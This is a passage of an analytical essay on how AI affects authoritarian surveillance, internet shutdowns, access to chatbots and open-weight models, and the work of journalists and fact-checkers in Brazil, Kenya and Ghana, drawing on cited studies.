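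Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that more repression made the AI less accurate, especially during political crises. The AI had learned from what people dared to write in quiet times, and in a crisis they wrote other things. Adding more Weibo posts barely helped, because those posts had the same gaps. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved accuracy significantly but didn't fully solve the problem. Law concludes that Chinese critics who write on foreign platforms should write plainly and avoid the puns and code words used inside China, so that censors can't collect those words and train on them.

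Yang's result may apply less to current language models, because he found that uncensored text helps and many of these models were trained on text from all over the world. A Chinese police force that downloads one therefore starts with much of what the Weibo data lacked. Models trained mainly on censored sources would still have a problem. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained language software on Baidu's online encyclopedia and on the Chinese Wikipedia, and the two versions associated very different adjectives with democracy and collective action. No model's training data includes code words that people invented last week, although a model can sometimes work out their meaning from context.

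Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) describe another problem in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, one that better data wouldn't solve. Suppose a government scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with a system that is right 99% of the time. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged is a threat. Making the system less sensitive means missing real opponents, while making it more sensitive means harassing more people who didn't oppose the government, some of whom may then turn against it.

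They say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, which seems too strong. Rechecking everyone flagged, as in the earlier estimate for messages, would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 if the second check were as accurate as the first and made different mistakes. Two language models trained on similar text will often make the same mistakes, so the real reduction would be smaller. Still, the number of false alarms depends on how good the checks are, and they are getting better and cheaper.

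### Finding organisers

To stop a protest, police need to know who is calling people together, where and when, but they don't need to know what the public thinks. Organisers can't hide these details as easily as citizens can hide their opinions, because strangers have to understand the message to turn up.

Chinese censors seem to have long prioritized preventing collective action. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before the censors could remove them. The censors often left criticism of the government alone but removed posts that could lead to collective action. Leaving criticism up also gives the government some honest information that it would lose under total censorship.

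Anastasopoulos and Lian accept part of this reply. They think AI works well when the state already has a suspect, and badly when it has to pick out risky people from a whole population. Two of their examples show how much a government can do with a known name or face. The Moscow metro's surveillance system identified a man who had staged a one-person protest in 2019. In China's Henan province, savers who had lost access to their money in a banking scandal planned to protest in 2022. Officials reportedly stopped them from travelling by turning their Covid health codes red, which required only a list of the bank's customers.

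The reply also explains why *AI-tocracy* could find an effect despite the information problem. Facial recognition isn't trained on what people say, so self-censorship can't make it less accurate, although wearing a mask can.

The information problem is more serious when a protest has no organiser to find. In 2022, anger about lockdowns had built up in many Chinese cities at once, and protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words to censor. Iran had installed AI cameras to find women who broke its dress code, but they didn't prevent an enormous uprising in January 2026. The government survived by shooting protesters, and also imposed the longest national internet shutdown recorded in Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026). Language models will therefore probably help police more against protests planned in messages police can read than against sudden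 anger that millions of people share.

If a government arrests every organiser early, it will see fewer small protests, which are one of the ways it learns what people are angry about. Unrest could then become less frequent but more dangerous when it comes. *AI-tocracy* counts episodes of unrest, so by its measure this would be a success.

### What data would show an effect

Researchers could reuse the weather design to study police use of language models. They would need the date on which each police force began using a model, which may be long after the contract, and an estimate of how many local messages the police can read. If the models help police prevent protests, weather that favours unrest should have less effect on protest after police adopt them. The change should be larger where people use apps that the police can read than where they use encrypted ones, and language models in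 hospitals and schools should make no difference.

If a language model deleted every post about a protest, the protest would disappear from any database built on social media, and the police would appear to have prevented it. Researchers would therefore need to measure unrest using sources the models don't filter, such as court files, complaints about unpaid wages and interviews with participants, which are slower to collect but harder to erase. They should also record how many people attended each protest and what the protesters won, so that a few huge protests don't look like less unrest than many small ones.

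Arrest records could provide an answer sooner, by showing whether police make the first arrest more quickly after the first message about a protest, and whether they arrest more people they had never watched before. Defence lawyers and human rights groups already collect some of this information.

In the United States, researchers could compare foreign students with American students at the same universities, since only the foreign students can lose their visas. Timing would help separate the effect of the software from the effect of fearing it. If foreign students posted less about politics when news of the AI reviews came out, and their posting didn't fall further once the reviews began, then the announcement was enough to deter them.

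## Who can be cut off from the internet and from AI models

A government that can't find a protest's organisers can still stop them from reaching people online by ordering phone companies to turn off the internet. It may also be able to keep them from using AI, since most people use language models through a company's website or app. Companies can refuse access too, and they don't always refuse the same people.

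### How governments cut off the internet

An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet access or of particular services, usually on a government's orders. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026) counts 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95, more than any other country, and India had 65. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns.

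Access Now's count of shutdowns is a poor guide to how many people lost access, because a block on one platform and a national blackout can each count as one shutdown. It includes only 20 shutdowns by the Russian authorities, although evidence is emerging of hundreds or thousands of disruptions there. It includes eight in Tanzania, but these included a five-day national blackout around the October 2025 election. The Tanzanian activist Maria Sarungi says the authorities shot and killed thousands of people during the blackout.

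Iran cut off most of its roughly 90 million people from the internet twice in 2026. The first shutdown began on 8 January, during mass protests, and lasted two to three weeks. The second began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked, and lasted 88 days, the longest national shutdown Freedom House has recorded. This one can't show whether shutdowns stop protests, because the government had already crushed them before it began. The January shutdown is only weak evidence, because security forces killed thousands of people in the same crackdown.

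Iran has changed how it shuts off the internet since 2019. Networks announce to the rest of the internet which addresses they can deliver to, and a country can cut itself off by withdrawing those announcements, as Iran partly did that year. In 2026, 80% to 88% of Iran's address blocks stayed announced while equipment discarded the traffic, according to *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026). Anyone watching only the announcements would have thought most of the country was online. This method also makes it easier to let some traffic through, as Iran later did.

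Not every government could shut down its country's internet. Bruce Schneier and Zach Rosson of Access Now, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), point out that shutdowns are easy where a country has only one mobile provider or two cables to the outside world.

### Whether shutdowns reduce protest

The clearest evidence that a shutdown can reduce protest comes from Myanmar. After the army seized power in 2021, people used Facebook to share information about demonstrations and document abuses. Six weeks later, the regime ordered phone companies to block all mobile data. The order covered the whole country, but places where more people had been online lost more access. In *Technology of liberation or control?*, Fertig used a model of how radio waves travel over terrain to estimate how many people in each township had a usable signal. He then compared well-connected and poorly connected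 townships before and after the shutdown.

Daily Facebook posts fell by more than half, and protests fell by about 25%. For every additional 10,000 connected people in a township, protests fell by a further 8% to 9%. Armed clashes and attacks on civilians showed no such pattern.

Well-connected townships are mostly urban, though. If soldiers also cracked down harder on cities in those weeks, some of the estimated effect would be due to the crackdown rather than the shutdown. A blackout also makes protests harder to report, so some may be missing from the data. But underreporting should have reduced the recorded violence as well, and there was no corresponding drop.

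The effect didn't last. The army arrested more and more people for political posts, and its supporters filled Facebook with propaganda and threats. The share of posts about politics fell. When the army imposed further shutdowns, Facebook activity again fell most in well-connected places, but protests no longer fell measurably. Fertig thinks people had begun to censor themselves, so losing Facebook no longer hurt the protest movement much. There may also have been fewer protests left to prevent.

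*Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) found a much stronger link in India between internet shutdowns and violent collective action than between shutdowns and peaceful protest. Rydzak concludes that people who can't communicate replace peaceful tactics with violent ones, which need less coordination. Shutdowns disrupted organised, peaceful protest, but very inconsistently. But officials tend to order shutdowns where they expect trouble, so violence might have followed anyway.

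*Disconnecting Dissent* (Schiller, 2024), a preliminary paper, deals with this problem by comparing subdistricts in India that lost their connection during a shutdown with adjacent ones that did not. When officials cut off a district, phones in some of its subdistricts can still pick up long-range towers in the district next door. Officials meant to cut off these places too, so the reason for the shutdown was the same. The comparison covers 214 shutdowns and counts events in the week before and the week after.

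| Average change after the shutdown | Subdistricts with a neighbour's signal | Subdistricts cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Riots | −0.46 | −0.21 |
| Protests | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Riots fell in both groups, but less than half as much where the internet actually went off. They probably fell in both because officials order shutdowns when unrest is at its height, so an official who saw only the decline could easily conclude that the shutdown had worked. The difference in protests between the two groups is small enough to be due to chance.

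The design is clever, but the sample is only 230 subdistricts because just one tower in a thousand has the necessary range. The subdistricts that were cut off had about 27% fewer people on average than the others. The result for riots is weaker under the most cautious statistical test. Schiller also leaves out Jammu and Kashmir, where shutdowns are so frequent that people may have learned to organise without the internet.

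Studies that compare more countries also disagree. *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo, 2020) examined daily protest data from African countries that imposed shutdowns between 2017 and mid-2019, and found that protests often continued as before or escalated. *A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests* (Ruohonen, 2021) found that countries with shutdowns and government monitoring of social media tended to have fewer protests. Neither study cleanly separates the effect of a shutdown from the circumstances that led to it.

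### Why the findings conflict

Counting peaceful protests and riots separately resolves part of the disagreement. A march needs a time, a place and some confidence that other people will come, while a riot can begin with whoever is already in the street. So it is plausible that shutdowns reduced demonstrations in Myanmar and prolonged riots in India. Neither study found that shutdowns reduced violence, the reason governments usually give for ordering them.

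Public anger probably also affects whether a government blocks messaging services. Ananyev, Petrova and colleagues (2026) model this decision in *Modern Communication Technologies, Protests, and Service Blocking*. If most people are satisfied, the government has no protest to prevent. If most are furious, they will protest even if they can't message each other. In between, people may protest only if messages convince them that enough others will join, so blocking is most useful to the government then. Ananyev and colleagues find the same pattern in data on actual blocks, but only where police presence is low.

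On this account, a shutdown fails when a government underestimates how angry people are. Bangladesh's government cut off the internet during the 2024 uprising and fell within weeks. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the country has since had its first year in a decade without a shutdown.

Rydzak and colleagues also stress that movements with strong offline organisation can fall back on it during a shutdown. They cite research that found Egypt's 2011 shutdown spread protest out, as local leaders took over separate pockets of resistance.

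None of these studies involves generative AI, but their results came from the loss of communication, so AI doesn't change them much. A better leaflet written by AI does little for a protester who has no network. The later shutdowns in Myanmar are more relevant because by then people could still get online but were afraid to organise there, and language models make it easier for police to create that fear. Fertig also finds that internet access is associated with more protest only in countries where the internet is relatively free, much as 3G lowered confidence in governments only where they didn't censor the internet. A government that can read most of what people write may prefer to leave the internet on.

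### What a shutdown costs

Shutting down the internet is expensive. A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct cost at $30 million to $40 million a day, with indirect losses perhaps twice as large, according to Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). At that rate, the direct cost over 88 days would be $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion. Uganda's blackout during its January 2026 election lasted 101 hours and cost about $16 million, according to an estimate reported in Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026).

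These figures are rough. *Free Discontinuity Regression* (2023) notes that a commonly cited method estimates losses from the size of a country's digital economy, its mobile phone use and an assumed multiplier, without measuring actual losses.

Shopkeepers, freelancers and phone companies bear most of the losses from a shutdown. The people who order it lose some tax revenue and risk angering citizens who had stayed at home. A ruler who thinks the alternative is being overthrown may consider that worthwhile. Long blackouts are harder to sustain, though, because about 10 million Iranians have jobs that depend on the internet.

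Governments have looked for cheaper ways to cut people off from the internet. Ethiopia went from shutting down all internet access to shutting down only mobile internet. Rydzak and colleagues explain that businesses in Africa mostly use fixed connections, while the people most likely to protest connect by phone.

### Access for a chosen few

During its long blackout, Iran began to grant internet access according to people's loyalty and usefulness. On 14 April, the government unveiled "Internet Pro", which gave state bodies and authorised businesses unfiltered access while most people could use only a domestic network, according to IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026). Senior officials already had special SIM cards for the global internet. One resident told DW that university staff, pro-government journalists and online propagandists got access, and that rich people could buy expensive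 VPNs, which disguise where traffic is going. At times, Tehran residents paid around $7.50 for a gigabyte of data, about 100 times the normal price.

Selective access changes who gains from a shutdown. A complete blackout hurts everyone, including officials, who need the internet to run the country. With Internet Pro, an official could still use a foreign chatbot to write and translate propaganda, while a protester could neither use the chatbot nor reach an audience online. Selective access can also remove the main objection to long shutdowns, that the economy needs the internet. In Iran it did so only partly, because online retail still collapsed.

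The same idea works in peacetime. When Iran began restoring access in late May, connectivity returned to about 86% of its earlier level but traffic to only about 40%. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) argues that the country may be moving to a permanent hybrid of access and shutdown. The authorities also punish individual critics by cutting off their SIM cards, which takes away much more than phone service, according to Ghazi's *Iranians Say SIM Card Cutoffs Have Become A Tool To Punish Critics*. Hendrix's *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet* (2026) reports that Russia has drawn up a list of state-backed sites that stay online during outages. One of them is a messaging app that Freedom House describes as loaded with surveillance features, so shutdowns push people onto services that the police can read.

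### Satellite links

A satellite connection doesn't pass through a local phone company, so a government can't simply order it shut off. Starlink, a satellite service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, was the main way around Iran's January blackout. Activists estimated that smugglers had brought some 50,000 terminals into the country and that about half were in use, according to NPR's *There's an internet blackout in Iran* (2026). That is about one working terminal for every 3,600 people. Activists say many videos of the protests reached the outside world through Starlink.

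A small number of Starlink terminals can get evidence out, but they can't replace the phones that a crowd uses to agree on where to meet. Using a terminal was also a crime. The government jammed signals in some neighbourhoods, and rights groups said it was hunting down users. The Space Review concludes that Starlink changed the flow of information in ways that mattered but didn't determine the outcome of the protests.

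Satellite links also give a private company the power to cut people off. In Iran, SpaceX appears to have waived its fee during protests that the American president supported. In Uganda, it disabled every terminal on 1 January 2026, two weeks before the election, after a request from the communications regulator (Internet Society, 2026). The opposition leader, Bobi Wine, appealed to Musk on social media, according to The Standard's *Uganda denies plans to block internet during election as Starlink restricted* (2026). The regulator had said it wouldn't block the internet, but Uganda was offline from 13 January through election day. President Yoweri Museveni, in power since 1986, was declared the winner.

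Ugandans and Iranians also turned to apps such as Bitchat, which pass messages from phone to phone by Bluetooth. Once installed, these apps work without any company's permission, but a message travels only as far as the chain of nearby users. Bitchat had a little over 28,000 downloads in Uganda in the first weeks of 2026, far too few to cover the country. Governments are also getting better at blocking satellite connections. Access Now's *Rising and resisting in the darkness* (2026) lists 14 satellite shutdowns in seven countries in 2025, up from four shutdowns in 2024.

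### Blocking and licensing chatbots

Most known cases of governments blocking chatbots outside autocracies had little to do with the political opposition. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about a month in 2023 over privacy concerns. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people. In a more political case, a Turkish court restricted access in July 2025 to Grok posts that insulted President Erdoğan.

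Blocking one chatbot does much less damage than shutting down the internet, because a party that loses ChatGPT can switch to another chatbot the same day. A government that wants to keep challengers from using AI at all has to block every foreign model and control the domestic ones. China comes closest to doing this. It blocks ChatGPT, and its rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch.

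A technical standard that China published in 2024 requires developers to have a bank of at least 500 test questions that their model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Developers also need at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second requirement stops companies from avoiding risk by making models that refuse to discuss politics at all.

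The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public, not models that an organisation uses only for its own work. A police analyst can therefore have a model that answers questions about protests freely, while a citizen's chatbot avoids them. This is another case of selective access, though it doesn't require cutting anyone off.

Democracies have considered licensing too. In March 2024, after Google's Gemini gave an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, India's government advised large platforms to get its permission before releasing undertested AI models. It dropped the requirement within two weeks, after the industry objected. A governing party that could delay a chatbot's release over an unflattering answer would have an advantage before an election.

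### When companies refuse

AI companies themselves block access from some countries. OpenAI hasn't offered its services in China, Russia or Iran, and in July 2024 it began blocking software developers who connected from places it doesn't serve. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned by entities in countries such as China, wherever those companies are based. The companies cite legal and security concerns, and they have good reasons not to help those governments.

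But a country restriction also excludes the government's opponents, and the state can probably get around it more easily. OpenAI banned users who appeared to be Chinese police and had got in despite the restrictions. Dissidents can use a VPN too, but the same police might arrest them for it.

Banning particular users is more precise, but it can also hurt challengers. In January 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman running against President Biden in the primaries. Phillips's supporters had paid for the chatbot. OpenAI's rules at the time barred political campaigning and impersonation without consent. The same rules applied to Biden's supporters, but a sitting president is already well known and has less need of a chatbot.

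### Whether states shape the answers

A government may not need to block a chatbot if it can influence what the chatbot tells people. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, by Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, compared how models from Chinese and other developers answered 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer more often, and their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. Differences in training data could explain some of the gap, but developers who have to pass a government test have an obvious reason to limit what their models say about politics.

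State media can also influence models made abroad. Language models learn from text collected from the web, where state media is free to read and other sites copy it widely, while many independent newspapers charge for access or don't allow copying. Waight, Yang and colleagues found text from China's state-coordinated media in a large public training dataset (*Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, 2025). Training an open-weight model on more of this text made its answers more favourable to the Chinese government. Commercial models also described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked the same questions in Chinese rather than English.

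Yang and Roberts had found something similar in 2021 with software trained on a censored encyclopedia. The newer work matters more to the balance of power because it suggests that incumbents with large state media gain influence over chatbots they neither own nor license. It measures what the models write, not what readers believe afterwards. The effect on any one reader may be small, since hidden persuasion moved American voters so little in the eight-week experiment. But it would apply to everyone who asks in that language, and an opposition newspaper that the state has closed can't add its own articles to the training data.

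### Models that run without permission

An open-weight model avoids most of these obstacles because users can keep its files on a laptop or a memory stick. Nobody can withdraw it, and it works during an internet blackout if the user downloaded it beforehand or can get a copy from someone who did.

The hardware needed to run a model depends mostly on its number of parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model. Compressed to four bits each, eight billion parameters take up about 4 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary laptop can hold. A trillion take up about 500 gigabytes, which requires a server with several specialised chips. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, and renting one means depending on an internet connection and on a company that can refuse service.

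A challenger that is cut off usually turns to a small model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025) that the best models able to run on one high-end gaming graphics card trailed the best models overall by six to twelve months. Larger open-weight models trailed by less. Benchmarks probably overstate small models' abilities somewhat, since developers can tune a model to do well on known tests.

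That is good enough for many jobs. Suppose a laptop can read 500 tokens a second, though this is a guess and the speed varies a lot with the machine. It would get through a million social media posts of 50 tokens each in about 28 hours. A newsroom could search a leaked archive this way without sending any of it to a foreign company, which also protects its sources.

Censorship built into an open-weight model can also be undone. In February 2025, the AI company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Beijing considers sensitive. Open-weight models protect challengers from being cut off, but they protect secret police too, because there is no company that might refuse to serve the government. To keep up with the 400 million messages a day in the earlier example, a government would need about 460 of those laptops, which any interior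 ministry can afford.

### Falling prices and the newest models

Those who can't run a good model themselves gain from falling prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop.

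This is strong evidence against one version of the concentration-of-power claim, that ordinary groups will never be able to afford AI as good as today's best. If the trend continues, most of them will be able to afford it within a few years, provided a company will sell it to them or somebody releases an open-weight equivalent.

The estimate is much weaker evidence against the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues worry about in *AI-Enabled Coups*, because their concern is access to the newest models and the estimate tracks the price of reaching a fixed score. As that price falls, the best models reach higher scores, and a company can keep its best model to itself regardless of price.

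How much this matters depends on how fast the best models improve. Suppose challengers always have what the leaders had six months ago. If ability, however measured, doubles every year, the leaders are about 1.4 times as able as the challengers. If it doubles every two months, they are eight times as able. Faster progress can therefore widen the gap even as it brings prices down more quickly.

The gap also matters more for some tasks than others. Once a model can transcribe a council meeting accurately or translate a leaflet well, a better one adds very little, so challengers lose almost nothing by waiting. But success at breaking into a computer system depends on being better than whoever is defending it. Most of what challengers and watchdogs want from AI is routine work like transcription and translation, while the routes to a coup that Davidson and colleagues describe rely heavily on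 work like hacking.

The harm from waiting for access also varies widely. A newsroom that reads a ministry's contracts two years late can still expose a bribe. But if a small group uses exclusive access to AI to take over a country, the group's opponents may get the same AI two years later, when the group already controls the courts, the police and the internet connection.

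## What watchdogs have gained so far

Finding a bribe in a ministry's contracts is only one step in limiting an official's power. A newsroom first has to obtain the contracts. After finding the bribe, it has to publish the story and get people to believe it, and then voters, courts or protesters have to punish the official. If any step fails, the official carries on as before.

Language models help watchdogs most with finding information, which is largely reading. They also help watchdogs explain their findings to more people. They can't make a government release a file or a prosecutor open a case, and fake video may make true reports harder to believe.

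### Searching Brazil's gazettes

Brazil has more than 5,500 municipalities, and many publish their laws, purchases and staff changes in official gazettes, mostly as long PDF files. *From Data Deserts to AI Oceans* (Campagnucci, 2024) explains why software struggled to read these files. Some cities identify a contractor by full name, others by trademark or tax number. Quantities may be written in words, and the format can change when the usual clerk is away.

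Open Knowledge Brasil's Querido Diário ("Dear Diary") project relies on volunteers who write small programs to download each city's gazettes and extract the text. Anyone can then search the text by keyword or connect their own software to it. Older language software could do things like pick out every company in a contract about climate change, but its developers had to decide in advance what to look for. With a language model, a resident could ask who won the contract to clean a river and whether the city had granted costly extensions before.

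Campagnucci described this as a possibility and warned that general models such as ChatGPT often made up answers. Models have improved a lot since 2024, but a lawyer or another specialist still has to check an accusation before anyone publishes it. Campagnucci thought the specialists' time might cost more than the technology.

*AI & the Struggle for Open Knowledge in Brazil* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the project now covers 469 municipalities, home to a third of Brazilians. More than 5,000 others are not yet covered. AI can help volunteers write the programs that download each city's gazette more quickly, but the city decides what the gazette includes.

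In May 2026, Brazil's federal government began a pilot that lets people ask questions about its data in ordinary language and trace the answers to the original dataset, according to Open Knowledge Foundation's *Brazil and OKFN partner to enable citizens to talk to national data* (2026). The pilot should help newsrooms without a data specialist, though it covers only data the government has chosen to release.

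### What newsrooms have done with searchable records

In 2024, floods in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul killed at least 160 people. Reporters at The Intercept Brasil used Querido Diário to establish that the chief inspector of a flood-protection contractor's work later joined the contractor's leadership. An official investigation still blamed nature for the disaster, though it noted failures in the floodgates, pumps and dikes. Schneier and Sanders don't mention a language model in their account, so the story is evidence for the value of searchable records rather than of generative AI.

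CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom in California, uses AI to produce "tip sheets" from its database on state politics. These point journalists to possible stories about influence or corruption, but a reporter still has to establish what happened.

In a larger example from 2024, The New York Times obtained more than 400 hours of recorded meetings of an American network of activists who disputed election results. The paper used language models to search the transcripts for topics and notable guests. Reporters then reviewed the passages themselves and checked every quotation against the recording. One person would need ten working weeks to listen to 400 hours of recordings. Transcribing them would cost about $120 at Google's current price.

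A reporter who checks the passages a model flags can dismiss an innocent one in a few minutes, but won't notice an important one that the model missed. A newsroom can estimate how much the model is missing by having someone read a random sample of the files it didn't flag.

### Explaining a tax bill in Kenya

The chatbots that Kenyans built during the 2024 protests did more to explain information than to find it. On 13 June, the software engineer Kelvin Onkundi released Finance Bill GPT, a custom version of ChatGPT that he had given the text of the bill and some news articles (Musau, 2024, *How custom ChatGPT tools became the new face of Kenyan civic education*). People could ask what a new levy meant or how much more they would pay for bread. The chatbot answered more than 50,000 questions within weeks, according to Nation's *When AI helped Gen Z take down the government*.

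On 26 June, President William Ruto said he wouldn't sign the bill. *Nation* gives the chatbot much of the credit, but its evidence is that his decision came after the chatbot's release. The 50,000 questions people asked it amount to about one for every thousand Kenyans. Volunteers were also explaining the bill on TikTok in local languages, and callers were bombarding members of parliament with messages. More than 50 people died in the unrest. The crowds gave Ruto a more direct reason to retreat, although the chatbot may have helped some people decide to join them.

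Corrupt Politicians GPT came closer to ordinary watchdog work. A user typed in a politician's name and received a dated list of scandals, with sources and the outcome of each case. The chatbot used information already on the web, which journalists, auditors or courts had uncovered, and made it easier to use in an argument. Musau gives no figures for the chatbot's accuracy, which matters because one invented scandal could defame an innocent politician and give guilty ones a reason to dismiss the whole list.

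The victory was partly temporary. Kenya passed another controversial finance bill in June 2025, and Global Voices' *How Kenyans are using AI during protests* (2025) reports no protests against it as large as the earlier ones. Objecting also remained dangerous even when tools made it easier. Police arrested Rose Njeri, a developer who had built a website for emailing objections to parliament's finance committee, though a court later threw out the charges. Human rights monitors had also documented at least 82 abductions of government critics.

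### Checking claims in Ghana

The Ghana Fact-Checking Coalition's *Countering Electoral Disinformation* (2025) describes eight days of joint work by three fact-checking organisations around Ghana's election of 7 December 2024. Software from the British charity Full Fact helped them spot claims, and two WhatsApp chatbots let the public send in doubtful material. A fact-checker then investigated each claim, and two editors had to approve the result.

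The coalition recorded 142 claims and published checks on 101 of them. More than half of the claims it investigated were false, and about a fifth were true. Another 29 were still open when the project closed, mainly for lack of evidence. Faster monitoring wouldn't have settled those cases, because someone had to get a document or reach a witness.

Most of the coalition's reach came from its partners. More than 100 media outlets carried its reports in English and 45 Ghanaian languages. The coalition also sent 72,627 text messages, which were useful in places with poor internet access but few for a country with almost 19 million registered voters.

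Another civic group, Penplusbytes, deployed a platform that used AI and keywords to monitor social and traditional media. The group's *Defending Democracy* (2024) explains that flagged items would go to election observers, who could alert the authorities. Research ICT Africa's *Exploring the role of coalitions in mitigating disinformation during Ghana's 2024 elections* concludes that disinformation did not significantly undermine the result, partly thanks to such cooperation. Penplusbytes was a partner in that study. The winner also led by about 15 percentage points, so the result would probably have been the same without any monitoring.

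Fact-checkers could not see some of the most useful evidence. OpenAI banned a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to write articles and comments supporting the ruling party's candidate. OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) links the accounts to a company with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI could see how the accounts used ChatGPT, while a fact-checker in Accra could see only the posts. When propaganda is written with a commercial chatbot, watchdogs may depend on the chatbot's company to identify who produced it.

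### The liar's dividend

Once people know that AI can fake evidence, a politician can dismiss real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from calling a real scandal fake, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a video of a real scandal involving one of four politicians who were no longer active. Some then saw a made-up response in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed that it is hard to know what is true these days, and another blamed political opponents.

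After written reports, the first response raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a claim that the story was fake. Calling the story fake also worked better than apologising and won over some supporters of the other party.

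Video was much harder to dismiss. In three of four tests, claiming that a video was fake brought no clear gain. In the fourth, just after the 2022 midterm elections, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

This difference matters for watchdogs that use language models, because their findings from contracts and gazettes normally reach the public as text. These watchdogs are getting better at producing the kind of evidence that politicians can most easily deny. Publishing the original documents should help. In another of the experiments, a fact-check removed the politician's gain.

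The protection that video offered may also have weakened, because "that video is fake" becomes a more believable excuse as fakes become more familiar. Schiff and colleagues finished their fieldwork in November 2022, before anyone could make a convincing video for a few dollars. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had already fallen from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the fourth.

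Challengers can also benefit from the "liar's dividend", the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake, although incumbents have more public contracts and decisions that such evidence could expose. Doubt about what is real can also hurt incumbents. In Gabon, an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped set off an unsuccessful military coup.

### When exposure costs an official something

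In 2016, before ChatGPT existed, Brazilian volunteers built Rosie, a bot that checked the expense claims of every member of Congress for signs of wrongdoing. It compared each claim with past spending of the same type and flagged oddities, such as a $2,000 lunch. People audited the flagged claims before reporting them.

The federal authorities didn't respond in 80% of the cases, though some politicians repaid money after the project shamed them on social media. People around the country wanted their own versions of Rosie for their city councils, but hardly any cities published expenses in a form Rosie could use. The code has had no substantial update for about six years, and its developers call the project dormant. A language model could now read the cities' messier records, but that wouldn't make prosecutors respond to the cases.

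Voters can punish officials whom prosecutors ignore. The best evidence that voters do this also comes from Brazil. In 2003, the Comptroller General, which is now testing plain-language questions, began using a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each one for about ten days to check its spending of federal money, then released the findings to the media.

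It was therefore random whether voters saw an audit before or after the municipal elections of October 2004. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, used this as a natural experiment to study 373 municipalities with first-term mayors who could stand again. For each, they counted the rigged contracts, diverted funds and inflated bills in the audit report. They then compared mayors whose audits came before the vote with mayors who had the same number of violations but whose audits came after it.

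On average, audits before the election had no clear effect on whether mayors were re-elected, because the effect depended on what the audits found. An audit that found two violations cut a mayor's chance of re-election by seven percentage points, and one that found three cut it by almost 14. By comparison, about 43% of the mayors audited after the vote won re-election. The main estimate is only borderline significant and leaves out 11 municipalities with more than five violations.

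Local radio made a large difference. The table shows how an audit before the election changed a mayor's chance of re-election, in percentage points.

| Violations found | No local radio station | One local radio station |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | +17 |
| Three | −4 | −16 |

In places with a local station, voters turned against corrupt mayors and rewarded clean ones, but elsewhere even three violations did a mayor little harm. Better scrutiny therefore helps challengers against dishonest incumbents but makes honest incumbents harder to beat.

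The lottery didn't determine which towns had radio stations, so towns with stations might have differed from the rest in other ways. Ferraz and Finan got similar results after allowing for differences such as education, population and political competition. Few people in small towns read newspapers, and only 34% of municipalities had a local AM station.

A language model could do part of the auditors' job. In Caculé, in the state of Bahia, the city required bidders for a sports complex to have 100,000 reais in capital and a particular quality certificate. Only one firm qualified, and it had paid the mayor kickbacks. Software could search thousands of tenders for conditions that shut out nearly every bidder. It would have been less useful in Capelinha, in Minas Gerais, where the city had used fake receipts for medical goods. The auditors found no entry for the goods in the stock records, which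 they had a legal right to inspect. A newsroom doesn't have that right.

### New costs for watchdogs

People can also use AI-generated text against watchdogs. Anyone can now generate hundreds of plausible tips about a politician. Checking 500 invented tips at 20 minutes each would take a reporter about a month of work. Floods of AI-written information requests would similarly burden an information office and delay its response to a newsroom's genuine request. A model can help sort the tips, but it will sometimes discard a true one.

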